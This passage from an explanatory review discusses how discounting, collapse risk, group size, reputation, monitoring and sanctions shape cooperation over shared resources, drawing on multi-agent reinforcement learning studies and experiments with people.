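| −8 | 0.955 | 0.979 |

When the discount factor is below the lower threshold, each agent does better by defecting, and the game is a tragedy of the commons. Between the two thresholds, it is a coordination game, in which each agent does best by matching the other. Above the higher threshold, each agent does best by cooperating whatever the other does, a game that Barfuss, Donges and colleagues call a comedy. Someone with a discount factor of 0.97 per year values a payoff 50 years away at 22 per cent of an immediate one.

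If a collapse is too mild or too short, no amount of patience can bring about a comedy. *Ecological Public Good*, part of the documentation for the modelling package pyCRLD, gives an example with the same payoffs, a collapse payoff of −4, a probability of collapse of 0.2 when both agents defect, and an average recovery time of ten steps. By the conditions above, mutual cooperation is stable from a discount factor of about 0.78, but an agent facing a defector does better by defecting at every discount factor.

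A larger group also needs a more severe collapse for the game to change type. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues found that, with many actors, the required impact approaches a fixed amount per actor that does not depend on how much contributions grow.

The game is about contributing to a public good, but the reasoning also applies to harvesting. In the exercise that accompanies *Dynamic Interactions*, agents choose between conserving the environment and using it intensively, and affect each other only through the risk of collapse. Suppose intensive use is worth 1 per step, conservation 0.5 and a degraded environment 0, and recovery again takes ten steps on average. If joint intensive use causes a collapse with probability 0.2 per step, mutual conservation is stable only at discount factors above 0.976. If the probability is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.71, so agents need less patience when each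 can do more damage. In *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem*, Joosten (2011) similarly concluded that the kind of social dilemma fishing crews face depends crucially on how they discount the future. The crews choose between a harmless technology and one that raises today's catch but reduces later ones.

### What the learners do between the thresholds

An incentive to cooperate only helps if agents can learn to follow it. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues studied learning in a two-agent game with a collapse payoff of −5, a 20 per cent chance of collapse under mutual defection and a 1 per cent chance of recovery. They ran 250 random starting points at each discount factor. Every pair learned to defect at discount factors below 0.7 and to cooperate at those above 0.85. In between, the outcome depended on how willing the agents were to cooperate at the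 start, and a tiny difference could change it.

Learning was also slowest near a discount factor of 0.75, where it took about twice as long as at low discount factors and about ten times as long as at high ones. Two of the learning paths seemed to have settled after roughly 180 steps, stayed there for over 200 more, and then moved to opposite outcomes. An experimenter who had stopped training at step 300 would have wrongly reported a stable result.

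Whether a pair cooperates also depends on its history. When Barfuss, Flack and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during learning, the agents switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83. When the researchers lowered it again, cooperation lasted until about 0.7. Agents that had already learned to cooperate therefore kept cooperating at discount factors too low for defectors to start. Something similar may have helped the apple-game agents of Willis and colleagues, which learned restraint in small groups and kept it in groups of up to four.

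These learners have a large advantage over the ones in the apple games. Cooperation is a single action available from the start, and the equations average out chance, so the agents learn as if they had a perfect model of their surroundings. An ordinary trial-and-error learner would have to experience collapses to learn how harmful they are. With Barfuss's global settings, it would then spend about 10,000 steps in a degraded world where its actions made no difference.

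A higher discount factor makes agents value delayed benefits more, which strengthens the incentive to remove rivals in Gathering and to preserve the environment in the collapse model. Agents can do both in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, so the effect of a higher discount factor there is hard to predict. Training agents in that game at several discount factors, with and without the tagging beam, would show which incentive is stronger.

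A severe enough risk can encourage cooperation even without repeated play. Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, trained 200 independent learners in a one-round game. Groups of six avoid a possible disaster if at least three members give up a tenth of their wealth. If too few do, each member may lose 70 per cent of what it has left. In this game, an agent whose contribution would decide the outcome should contribute if the risk is above about 9 per cent. The paper cites earlier work in which higher risk led to more cooperation. In its own experiments, groups reached the target less often when some members faced a higher risk than others, because the agents at low risk cut their contributions by more than the agents at high risk raised theirs.

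### Worlds that never reset

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed the reset between episodes. They extended the commons game to a map of 200 by 400 squares with thousands of agents and ran it for a million steps. Unlike in the original game, a few resources appear spontaneously, so a bare area can recover.

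The agents in this world receive no reward. Each has an energy level that depends on what it eats. An agent dies if its energy falls too low, and reproduces if its energy stays high enough for long enough. Offspring inherit the parent's neural network with random changes. Behaviour therefore evolves across generations, although each network also has a memory that lets an agent adjust during its life.

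Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations because the resource and the population grew too fast. Hamon and colleagues analysed one of the surviving runs in detail. At first, resources were plentiful and most agents kept moving. As the population grew, the resource nearly disappeared, and from about step 200,000 more agents stayed near one patch and waited for it to spread. Both the agents that stayed and those that kept moving were still present at the end.

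Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 evolved agents alone on small maps. Nine of them, which they call sustainable foragers, ate less readily when resources were abundant than when they were scarce. The label is a little generous, since eating more readily where little is left destroys a patch in the original commons game. Hamon and colleagues suggest that a sparse patch spreads too slowly to be worth waiting for, so the agent eats what is there and leaves.

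Competition temporarily weakened this restraint. When the tested agents could reproduce and newcomers appeared beside them, average consumption rose significantly. The group then slowed down again and its members spread out, staying close to resources without eating them.

The study shows that some restraint can appear without resets, but not that removing resets caused it. The study had no matching run with resets, and it also replaced learning from reward with selection by survival. Restraint may also have spread because offspring grow up beside their parents and inherit the patch, so a parent that spares food feeds its own descendants. Hamon and colleagues leave that possibility for later work. After each of the three collapses, the population had no second chance to learn from its mistakes, because the world did not reset.

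### Recognising who did what

The threat of retaliation is effective only if agents know who defected. In larger groups, reputation can also sustain cooperation between agents that have never met, because an agent that helps others now may later receive help from those who saw or heard about it.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, studied people and learning agents playing Clean Up, a game in which players collect apples from an orchard, but the apples grow only if someone gives up time to clean a polluted river. Human groups cooperated well when players could identify one another and track reputations, but failed to organise when everyone was anonymous. Artificial agents showed the same difference.

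Both kinds of group took turns at cleaning. In a later account of the same work, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that other solutions were available. The agents that Danassis and colleagues trained on the fishery also took turns, but they did so by following a meaningless counter that gave them no information about one another.

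The artificial agents in Clean Up had a built-in motivation to care about reputation. This makes them a plausible model of people, who already care about reputation when they enter the laboratory, but it leaves open whether agents rewarded only for collecting apples would learn to care about it. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, found that a reputation system alone was not enough to steer learning agents towards cooperation, but that it worked when combined with intrinsic rewards. This is probably because a good reputation is useful only if other agents already treat those with good reputations better, and at the start of training none of them do.

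Researchers often also supply the rule for judging reputations. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead lets reputations emerge among the agents, and reports more cooperation. If agents agree on which of them have bad reputations and treat those agents worse, they have begun to sanction them, which is most of what a norm requires.

When agents know each other's records, they can also choose their partners, so a defector loses future partners as well as future goodwill. Partner choice helps less in a commons, where users can refuse to trade with an agent that overfishes but still have to share the lake with it.

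### People, uncertain endings and known ones

Experimenters can set the chance that a game continues, though they cannot set a person's discount factor. If another round follows with probability 0.75, a player who cares only about total earnings should weight next round's payoff by 0.75. The threshold of $(T-R)/(T-P)$ then applies to that probability. People in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas generally cooperate more when another round is more likely, but passing the threshold does not guarantee cooperation among either people or learning agents.

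In some laboratory commons games, the chance that the game ends rises with the group's total harvest. Players then have two reasons to hold back, because overharvesting depletes the resource and makes the game more likely to end early. This design is close to the collapse model of Barfuss, Donges and colleagues.

Repeated interaction often fails to protect a shared resource. In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures*, Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues (2020) had 16 groups in China and 15 in Spain harvest a virtual forest. Only one group in each country settled at the forest's maximum sustainable yield, so the failure is unlikely to be peculiar to one culture. Some groups in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's experiments also failed, despite fast regrowth.

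If players know which round is last, a selfish player will defect in it because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure later cooperation, so a selfish player defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People rarely reason that far, but their cooperation tends to fall as a known end approaches. An uncertain end blocks this reasoning, though it may not make everyone cooperate. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) reports that when players are unsure how long they have, they respond more to what others in the group do, but behaviour also becomes more polarised.

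Heavy harvesting in the final round of a commons experiment is harder to interpret than defection in the final round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a fishing game where leftover fish are worth nothing, a sole owner would catch them all in the last round, and so would a group that cooperated perfectly. To find out whether earlier restraint depended on the threat of retaliation, an experimenter could pay players for the fish they leave behind. If players still caught all the fish in the last round, they had held back earlier only because more rounds were coming.

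## Group size

A fisher who expects to use the same lake for decades still bears only part of the damage from overfishing, and that part shrinks with every boat that joins. As with the extra tonne of fish earlier, a user who takes one more unit bears only an equal share of the later loss. If the unit is worth $v$ to the taker and costs the $N$ users $c$ in future harvest, a selfish user takes it whenever

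$$v > \frac{c}{N}$$

In this invented case, the unit is worth 1 now and costs the group 5 later.

| Users | Taker's share of the loss | Taker's net gain | Group's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −4 |

Suppose a user gains 1 by overusing the commons and causes damage of 5, which all members, including the user, share equally. The group has a net loss of 4 whatever its size. In a pair, the user bears 2.5 of the damage and ends up worse off, but in a group of 50 the user bears only 0.1 and still gains. The damage would have to exceed 50 to deter a selfish member of the larger group.

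In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson popularised the argument that large groups are unlikely to organise collective action. According to *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, social scientists have commonly believed this since then.

The formula predicts a threshold rather than a steady decline. With these numbers, restraint benefits a selfish user in groups of up to four but not in groups larger than five. Adding more members hardly changes the incentive, because a selfish user already takes the unit. Willis and colleagues' apple harvesters sustained the supply in groups of up to four and exhausted it in groups of five or more. They behaved as if they had crossed such a threshold, but other things also change when a group grows.

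### Scarcity, noise and monitoring

In a larger group, each user has less of the resource to draw on, unless the resource grows with the group. On the lake from the earlier examples, four boats can land 25 tonnes each indefinitely from a stock of 500 tonnes. Eight boats landing 25 tonnes each empty the lake in the fifth year. Crowding can also strengthen the case for restraint. A spared tonne adds nothing to next year's growth when the stock is 500 tonnes, but adds 0.2 tonnes when the stock is 250 tonnes. More boats therefore raise $c$ while dividing it into smaller shares.

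Learning also gets harder as the group grows, because an agent has to separate the effect of its own harvesting on its later rewards from the effects of $N-1$ other agents. If the others vary their harvests independently, the random variation they cause in its rewards grows with $\sqrt{N-1}$. An agent among ten users therefore needs about nine times as many trials to detect its own effect as an agent in a pair, and an agent among fifty needs about 49 times as many. These figures are rough, since learning agents don't vary independently and their behaviour drifts over time.

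Users find it harder to keep track of one another as the group grows. *Anonymous monitoring enables turn-taking and sustainability in collective resource governance* (Itao and Kaneko, 2025) compares three ways of monitoring a group of $M$ users. If everyone watches everyone else, the total effort grows with $M^2$, from 2 one-way observations in a pair to 90 in a group of ten and 2,450 in a group of fifty. If a central authority keeps a record on each user, the effort grows at least in proportion to $M$. If users monitor only an average, such as the groundwater level, the effort need not grow at all, but they can't tell from the average who took too much.

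### Separating size from scarcity

All four effects can make a larger group fail, but they need different remedies. More fish would relieve scarcity without making anyone bear a larger share of the loss. Better records would expose overfishers but would not help an agent that hasn't yet learned that fish need time to breed. An experiment that only adds agents to a fixed map cannot separate these causes.

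Willis and colleagues' experiment does not separate the effect of group size from that of competition for the resource, because each agent that joined increased competition for the apples. The recovery in the original commons game has the same problem, because tagging reduced both the number of agents in play and the pressure on the stock.

A clean comparison between group sizes keeps the stock and its regrowth per user constant, and also the share of the stock that the whole group can take in one step. Each agent should get the same amount of training and the same information about the others. The experimenter can then vary one effect at a time, without changing the number of agents:

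| Effect to test | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|
| Diluted loss | How much of the group's future loss each agent bears |
| Scarcity | Stock per agent |
| Noisy learning | Whether the other agents keep learning or follow fixed policies |
| Monitoring | What each agent can see of the others' harvests |

Giving every agent the group's average reward tests whether dilution explains a large group's failure. An agent that takes an extra unit then receives only $v/N$ for it and still loses $c/N$, so it gains only if the group does. If the group still fails under this rule, dilution cannot be the reason.

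Enlarging the resource can introduce a new problem when regrowth is local. On a map twice as large with twice as many agents, each agent may still meet the same few neighbours at the same few patches. The $N$ that matters for the incentive is the number of agents sharing a patch, which then stays the same.

The fishery experiment by Danassis and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of group size, because it held stock per agent constant across groups of 2 to 64. Scarcity therefore cannot explain why the largest groups did worse, but the experiment does not separate the effect of dilution from that of noisy learning.

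### Punishment in populations of 5 to 30

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) found that population size made little difference. At the start of an episode, each agent gets a partner for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some versions, the simulation assigns partners at random. In others, each agent chooses a partner based on everyone's reputation, and the chosen agent cannot refuse. After every round, agents decide whether to punish. Direct punishment targets an agent's own partner, while third-party punishment targets someone in another pair.

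An agent's reputation rises by 1 when it cooperates and falls by 1 when it defects. It rises by 2 when the agent punishes a defector and falls by 3 when it punishes a cooperator. Each agent learns with separate neural networks for choosing partners, playing and punishing.

Dasgupta and Musolesi's main experiments used five agents and ran for 2,000 episodes, with twenty repeats. They then tried populations of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, always with partner selection, and all converged to cooperation at similar rates. Larger populations cooperated slightly more under third-party punishment, but there was no meaningful pattern by size under direct punishment.

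These populations cooperated only because agents gained by punishing defectors. Punishing took 10 units from the punisher and 3 from the target. In the version where agents cooperated, an agent that punished a defector received 12 units back, a net gain of 2. When it received only 7, a net loss of 3, the agents never learned to punish, so no combination of mechanisms led to cooperation. Good reputations and the chance of being chosen as a partner did not make up for the loss.

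In the five-agent runs, agents learned to cooperate even when their partners were random. Partner selection raised cooperation somewhat under direct punishment and smoothed out small cycles of defection and punishment, but it slightly slowed learning under third-party punishment. In every version with partner selection, agents learned to choose cooperators almost every time, so defectors lost partners as well as payoff. Dasgupta and Musolesi varied population size only with partner selection, so partner selection may explain why the larger populations kept cooperating.

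The result is weak evidence about a commons, because agents in this game interact in pairs even in a population of 30. A defector harms one partner, whether there are three other agents in the population or 28, so adding agents doesn't spread the harm more thinly. The game also has no shared stock to deplete, and reputations are public, complete and accurate at every population size, so there is no monitoring problem. Agents in larger populations do have more partners to choose from and learn about, and they coped with that.

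Experiments with larger populations tend to have similar limits. Dasgupta and Musolesi cite a 2021 study in which third-party punishment promoted cooperation among up to 128 agents, but those agents also played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merhej and colleagues trained 200 learners, but the learners faced their disaster in groups of six. Hamon and colleagues put thousands of agents on one map, but the population rose and fell with the food supply instead of being set by the experimenter. Many language-model experiments use groups of only three or five.

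### Monitoring only the average

Itao and Kaneko modeled a shared resource and asked whether a group could sustain it if each player knew only the size of the stock, its own wealth and the group's average wealth.

In each group, $M$ players share a stock $x$ between 0 and 1, which grows to $2x - x^2$ before each harvest. A player either waits or takes a fraction $0.9/M$ of the stock, so a whole group harvesting together takes 90 per cent at any size. Wealth falls by a quarter per step unless the player harvests. A player with wealth $y$ harvests when

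$$x + Sy + A\bar{y} > 0$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the group's average wealth. The two numbers $S$ and $A$ make up the player's strategy. They stay fixed for a generation of 1,000 steps and then evolve. Wealthier players leave more offspring, which inherit the strategy with random changes and join new groups at random.

Over 3,000 generations, $S$ became negative and $A$ positive. Itao and Kaneko sum up the resulting rule as "wait when rich, harvest when below average". One of their tests used $S = -20$ and $A = 17$. With these values, if the stock is 0.5 and average wealth is 0.12, a player harvests when its own wealth is below 0.127. Players who have just harvested are above that level, so they wait while others take a turn.

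Players following the same rule also punish overharvesting. If a greedy player raises the average to 0.15, the others start harvesting at any wealth below about 0.153. They take more, the stock falls, and both the greedy player and the others earn less. In one simulated group, the players reacted to an accidental extra harvest but returned to their old pattern within 15 steps. When a player kept overharvesting, the others kept retaliating and the stock settled towards a lower level.

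This response depends on what other players do, but it penalizes everyone who uses the resource, including those who showed restraint.

Larger groups needed more favourable conditions to reach sustainable use. Itao and Kaneko measured the difficulty by the number of separate groups a population needed before sustainable harvesting evolved. With more groups, a good combination of strategies is more likely to arise, and groups that manage their resource well can outcompete those that don't. When group size stayed fixed, the minimum number of groups was about $e^{0.23M}$. When groups started small and grew gradually over generations, it was about $M^{1.5}$.

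| Players per group | Groups needed at a fixed size | Groups needed with gradual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 99 | 89 |
| 30 | 992 | 164 |
| 50 | 98,700 | 354 |

The formulas are approximate fits, so the higher figure for gradual growth at ten players probably means little. The simulations had at most 1,000 groups, so the figure of 98,700 is an extrapolation.

Itao and Kaneko explain the exponential rule by the probability that every member of a group independently finds a workable strategy. The fitted figure of 0.23 corresponds to a 79 per cent chance for each player. Everyone in a group of ten would then succeed about one time in ten, and everyone in a group of fifty about one time in 100,000. In a group that grows gradually, newcomers inherit working strategies, and the remaining problem is to stop selfish strategies from spreading.

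The table shows how hard it is for larger groups to evolve a shared rule when they monitor only an average. It leaves out the effort of monitoring, because players in this model learn the average without effort. Itao and Kaneko suggest that very large societies may need records of individual behaviour and sanctions aimed at defectors, but they did not test this.

The advice to start with a small group and expand it has some support from Willis and colleagues, whose learning agents kept their restraint until the fifth agent joined. Itao and Kaneko cite experiments with people in which formal rotations often broke down once the group expanded.

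### People in one-shot games

Experiments with people show that larger groups can cooperate more or less than smaller ones, depending on what else increases with group size. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested this on an online labour market with two games, each played once, without punishment or communication.

In a public goods game, each player had 10 cents and could put any part of it into a pool. Every cent in the pool paid half a cent to each member of the group. If everyone contributed all their money, each person received 20 cents in a group of four and 200 cents in a group of forty. The 66 people in the large-group condition contributed significantly more than the 62 in the small-group condition (p = 0.0002).

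The other game was a Prisoner's Dilemma for two or eleven players. Each player could give up 10 cents to create 30 cents for the other players to share. In a pair, the partner received all 30 cents, and in a group of eleven, each of the other ten received 3 cents. If everyone cooperated, each player received 30 cents in either group size. In this game, players cooperated less in the larger group (75 people compared with 78, p = 0.04).

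Barcelo and Capraro conclude that a larger group size by itself reduces cooperation, and that larger groups may cooperate more only when their size also raises the benefit of cooperating or lowers its cost. In most commons, adding members does little to raise that benefit. In a fishery, for example, the fish left in the water produce a limited amount of new growth, and what one boat catches is lost to the others.

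However, neither game tests the $c/N$ argument, because the selfish incentive was the same at both group sizes. Contributing 10 cents to the pool cost a selfish player 5 cents whether the group had four members or forty, and giving money away in the other game always cost 10 cents. Participants must have been responding to something else, such as how much good they could do for others or what they expected others to choose.

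In a later experiment, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) capped the benefit of cooperation (*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*). They assigned 1,195 people to groups of twelve sizes, from 3 to 100. Every cooperator gave up 10 cents, but only the first ten in a group raised everyone's payment, by 5 cents each.

Capraro and Barcelo found that cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points per additional member between 3 and 15 members, then fell by about 0.18 points per additional member up to 100. Both trends were statistically significant. But they split the data at 15 because cooperation was highest there, which makes a peak easier to find. When they fitted a single curve to the data instead, it had no significant bend.

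Ten cooperators already produce the full benefit, so in a group of 100 the group does best if the other 90 keep their money. The fall in cooperation in larger groups is therefore not necessarily a failure. A fishery is different because ten careful boats cannot protect the stock if the other 90 overfish.

### A best size for guarding a forest

In the field, a group also needs enough people and money to protect its resource. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, studied this in China's Wolong Nature Reserve, where about 1,200 households live. From 2001, the reserve paid households to watch for illegal logging. It assigned parcels of forest to groups of 1 to 16 households, and households could not choose their parcel or their group. If inspectors found logging that the group had not reported, every household in the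 group lost the same amount of pay.

Effort per household was highest in groups of eight or nine, at 9.2 working days a year. Forest cover increased most in parcels with nine households, by 15.8 per cent between 2001 and 2007. Both peaks come from fitted curves that control for factors such as the slope of the land and the household's distance from the main road.

Yang and colleagues traced the peak to two opposing effects. Each additional household raised the probability that a household would free ride, doing no monitoring, by 15 per cent. But larger groups were more likely to punish members who failed to do their share. Each additional household strengthened this enforcement by 10 per cent, and strong enforcement reduced free riding by 52 per cent. By the definition used here, the groups with such penalties had a norm of monitoring, so group size helped to create the norm but also made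 it harder to uphold.

An invented example shows how a group can have a best size. Suppose a forest needs 40 days of patrols a year and each participating household gives 10, but the share of households that participate falls as the group grows.

| Households | Share that participates | Patrol days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 32 |
| 8 | 60% | 48 |
| 12 | 40% | 48 |
| 16 | 20% | 32 |

The group of four is too small, although its households are willing to work. The group of sixteen is large enough, but too few households take part. If penalties kept participation at 60 per cent in the group of sixteen, it would provide 96 days of work and outperform all the other groups. The best size therefore depends on the group's rules and on how much work the resource needs.

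The evidence from Wolong is stronger than most because households did not choose their groups. However, the reserve did not assign them at random. It gave larger groups distant parcels and slightly higher pay. Yang and colleagues found that distance and pay had only linear relationships with effort, so these could not have produced the hump-shaped curve. Only two parcels had groups of 15 or 16 households, but the curve for forest cover remained when the researchers left them out.

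A shortage of money could produce the same hump-shaped relationship. If villages hire guards for their forests instead of having residents patrol, a small village may be unable to afford a guard's wage, while a large one may have more trouble getting everybody to contribute. A medium-sized village could therefore manage best.

Field studies elsewhere disagree about whether group size helps, harms or has no effect. Poteete and Ostrom (2004), in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action*, attribute this partly to inconsistent definitions and partly to nonlinear relationships. Olson, for instance, counted everyone who could have joined a group, while Yang and colleagues counted its actual members. At Wolong, a study of only groups of two to eight households would have found that size helps, and a study of only groups of ten to sixteen would have found that it harms. Poteete and Ostrom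 also stress that institutions influence the effect of size, as penalties did at Wolong.

Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* describes a study of hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that managed forests and pastures collectively. Between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries, the region's population more than doubled, but the average size of these communities stayed stable because those that grew too large split into two or more. Their size was similar whether they managed forest or pasture, which suggests that the difficulty of organising people limited it more than the resource did. If a community divided its land when it split, each new group had fewer users but about as much land per person, so the split changed group size without changing scarcity.

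## Sanctions and the step from restraint to a norm

In the groups at Wolong that penalised idle members, someone had to impose the penalties. Doing so takes effort and may start a quarrel, while every household benefits from better patrols, so each member would rather leave the job to someone else. Punishing people who show no restraint is therefore a social dilemma, as restraint itself is, and this is known as the second-order problem.

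The earlier example of five boats left out the cost of punishing. The four boats that hold back earn 8 each when the fifth overfishes, and would earn 10 each if it held back too. If one of the four forces the fifth to hold back, at a cost of 3, the fleet as a whole gains 2, but the boat that acted ends up 1 worse off while the other three are each 2 better off. If two boats split the cost, each pays 1.5 to gain 2, so punishing can be worthwhile once others join in but is hardest to start alone.

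Another obstacle is that punishment deters mainly by changing what the target learns over thousands of episodes, while the punisher's return includes only rewards from the current episode. An agent would therefore have little reason to punish even if it received the whole benefit of deterrence.

An agent will still use a beam if doing so brings it more reward than it loses. In the commons game, tagging helped an agent by removing a competitor, whether or not that competitor had overharvested. Dasgupta and Musolesi got agents to punish defectors by giving them a reward larger than the penalty for punishing. Other researchers have used less direct ways to motivate punishment.

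### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, adapting a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people. Agent $i$'s reward at step $t$ becomes

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

Here $r_i^t$ is what the agent earns in the game. The first sum penalizes the agent for doing worse than others, like envy, and the second penalizes it for doing better, like guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, so being behind lowers the agent's reward 100 times as much as being ahead by the same amount.

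Agents pick apples at different moments, so comparing single steps would tell them little. The formula instead compares running scores in which older rewards fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ and a second constant $\lambda$ set how fast they fade. Every agent can see every score.

In both of the games that Hughes and colleagues used, a fine takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from its target. Suppose four of the five agents have a score of 2 and the fifth has 10. Each of the four then loses $\frac{5}{4} \times 8 = 10$ points per step to envy. If one of them fines the leader, it loses 1 point and the leader drops far behind. The agent that fired is now 1 point behind the other three, so it loses another 3.75 points to envy. Together these losses come to 4.75 points instead of 10, so the agent is better off fining the leader. A selfish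 agent would only have lost a point. Without the fine, the leader would have lost only 0.4 points to guilt, at $\beta = 0.05$.

In Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples, one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined the others when they overconsumed. Guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that guilt is a poor guide to restraint because it varies with the layout of the apples, which changes quickly.

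The group ate many more apples than plain learners did, but lost a large part of the gain to fines.

The results were reversed in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. In groups of five guilty agents, two ended up doing most of the cleaning. An agent can relieve its guilt by cleaning, since that produces apples for others. Envy didn't help, because fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

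When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. Without the delay, the signals arrive during the overharvesting, so an agent has less need to connect an apple eaten now with a much later shortage.

It is less clear that the envious agents enforced a rule against overharvesting. These agents envy whoever has earned more. In Harvest that is often an agent stripping a patch, but they would also target a careful agent beside a rich patch. In their theoretical analysis, Hughes and colleagues assume that defectors receive most of the fines, and they give reasons why this might happen. One is that avoiding the agent with the beam may itself be a form of restraint. If so, some of the improvement came from agents fleeing, much as some came from time-outs in the original commons game.

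A simpler test showed that envious agents will harm others who have done nothing wrong. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that destroyed the richer one's remaining apples. Selfish agents never pressed the button, but envious agents did, even though they gained no apples from it.

Guilty agents hold back without punishing anyone, so selfish agents can exploit them. Cooperation in Cleanup required a population made up largely of guilty agents.

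### Learning what the group punishes

Agents with envy or guilt have to see everyone's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that rewards may be private or proprietary, and that people can't publish theirs. They designed an agent that learns from public sanctions instead, just as a driver new to a city can learn local customs by noticing who gets honked at.

The agent works as follows.

1. The system records every disapproval and approval (firing or not firing when another agent is in range), along with what the agent with the beam saw. All agents receive all the records.
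2. Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that takes an image of the scene and estimates the probability $\Psi$ that a member of the group would fire.
3. When the agent fires, it receives a bonus if its classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty if it did not:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it fires and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it fires and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not fire} \end{cases}$$

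4. It learns by trial and error to maximise the sum of its game reward and $\Omega$.

(These $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to envy and guilt.) The agent gets no bonus for obeying a rule, so it obeys only if the others punish violations often enough to make obeying worthwhile.

The classifier's training can turn a weak pattern of punishment into a strong one. Agents decline to fire far more often than they fire, so Vinitsky and colleagues gave firing and not firing equal total weight. Suppose, for example, that idlers and workers are equally common, and that agents fire at idlers 3 per cent of the time and at workers 1 per cent. With this weighting, the classifier puts the probability of disapproval at about 0.60 for an idler and 0.33 for a worker. It therefore classes idling as disapproved, although agents let idlers go 97 per cent of the time. The bonus then rewards firing at idlers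 and the penalty discourages firing at workers, so the gap between the two firing rates widens, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect.

The tests used two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. The agents must agree on a colour, and each would rather eat than plant. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on clearing one kind, so the agents must agree on which kind to clear, and each would rather eat than clean.

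An agent takes on the colour it last planted or cleaned, and tends to turn grey if it eats without working. One hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the agent for another 25 steps.

The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm (A3C) without the bonus for punishing in line with the group. Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game, agents with the bonus earned more on average, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. In the berry game, the leading colour came to occupy more than half of the field on average. In the pollution game, agents with the bonus were more likely to concentrate on one kind of pollution.

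The agents hit each other about as often as the comparison agents did in the berry game, and more often in the pollution game, so they did not achieve this by fighting less. Instead, they changed whom they hit. In the berry game, they were more likely to hit an agent that was idle or had planted the second most common colour than one that had planted the most common colour. This evidence was missing from the original commons game, and it makes the pattern a norm under the definition used here.

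The norm was not always a good one. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who didn't, the group could settle on blue, which nobody prefers. A blue field gives every agent 1 point per berry, while a red or green field gives half the agents 2 points and the rest 1. For the same number of berries, the blue group therefore earns a third less than it could, and any agent that tries to change the colour gets punished. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that some games might produce only harmful or unfair norms.

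They also varied the design in the pollution game, with ten runs of each version:

- When agents learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, they still did better than the comparison agents, but not as well as with public records. Each agent had fewer examples to learn from.
- When the bonus and the penalty were both 0.9, instead of 1 and 2, the group's return fell slightly.
- When the classifiers kept learning throughout, the return rose sharply at first and then fell away.

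The last result is a serious limitation. In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. They suspect that a classifier that keeps learning forgets a rule once everyone obeys it, because its training data no longer includes violations, or that it learns from stray hits to mark workers for punishment. Under either explanation, the norms survived partly because the researchers froze the classifiers while they were working well.

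The colours helped too, by letting an agent recognise an idler without having watched it. But in an early version of the berry game, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid being mistaken for idlers, so Vinitsky and colleagues changed the rules to stop this. In a fishery, a boat that has overfished looks much like one that has not, unless someone inspects its catch. The two games also reward work rather than restraint, so they don't show that the same agent would learn to spare the last apple in a patch.

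### A pointless taboo as practice

To punish well, an agent has to recognise an offender, chase it and aim. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies how agents learn these skills when the rules are fixed in advance.

Eight agents at a time, from a population of twelve, collect berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent starts getting only 1 point for every further berry. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so it has great trouble working out which one caused the drop.

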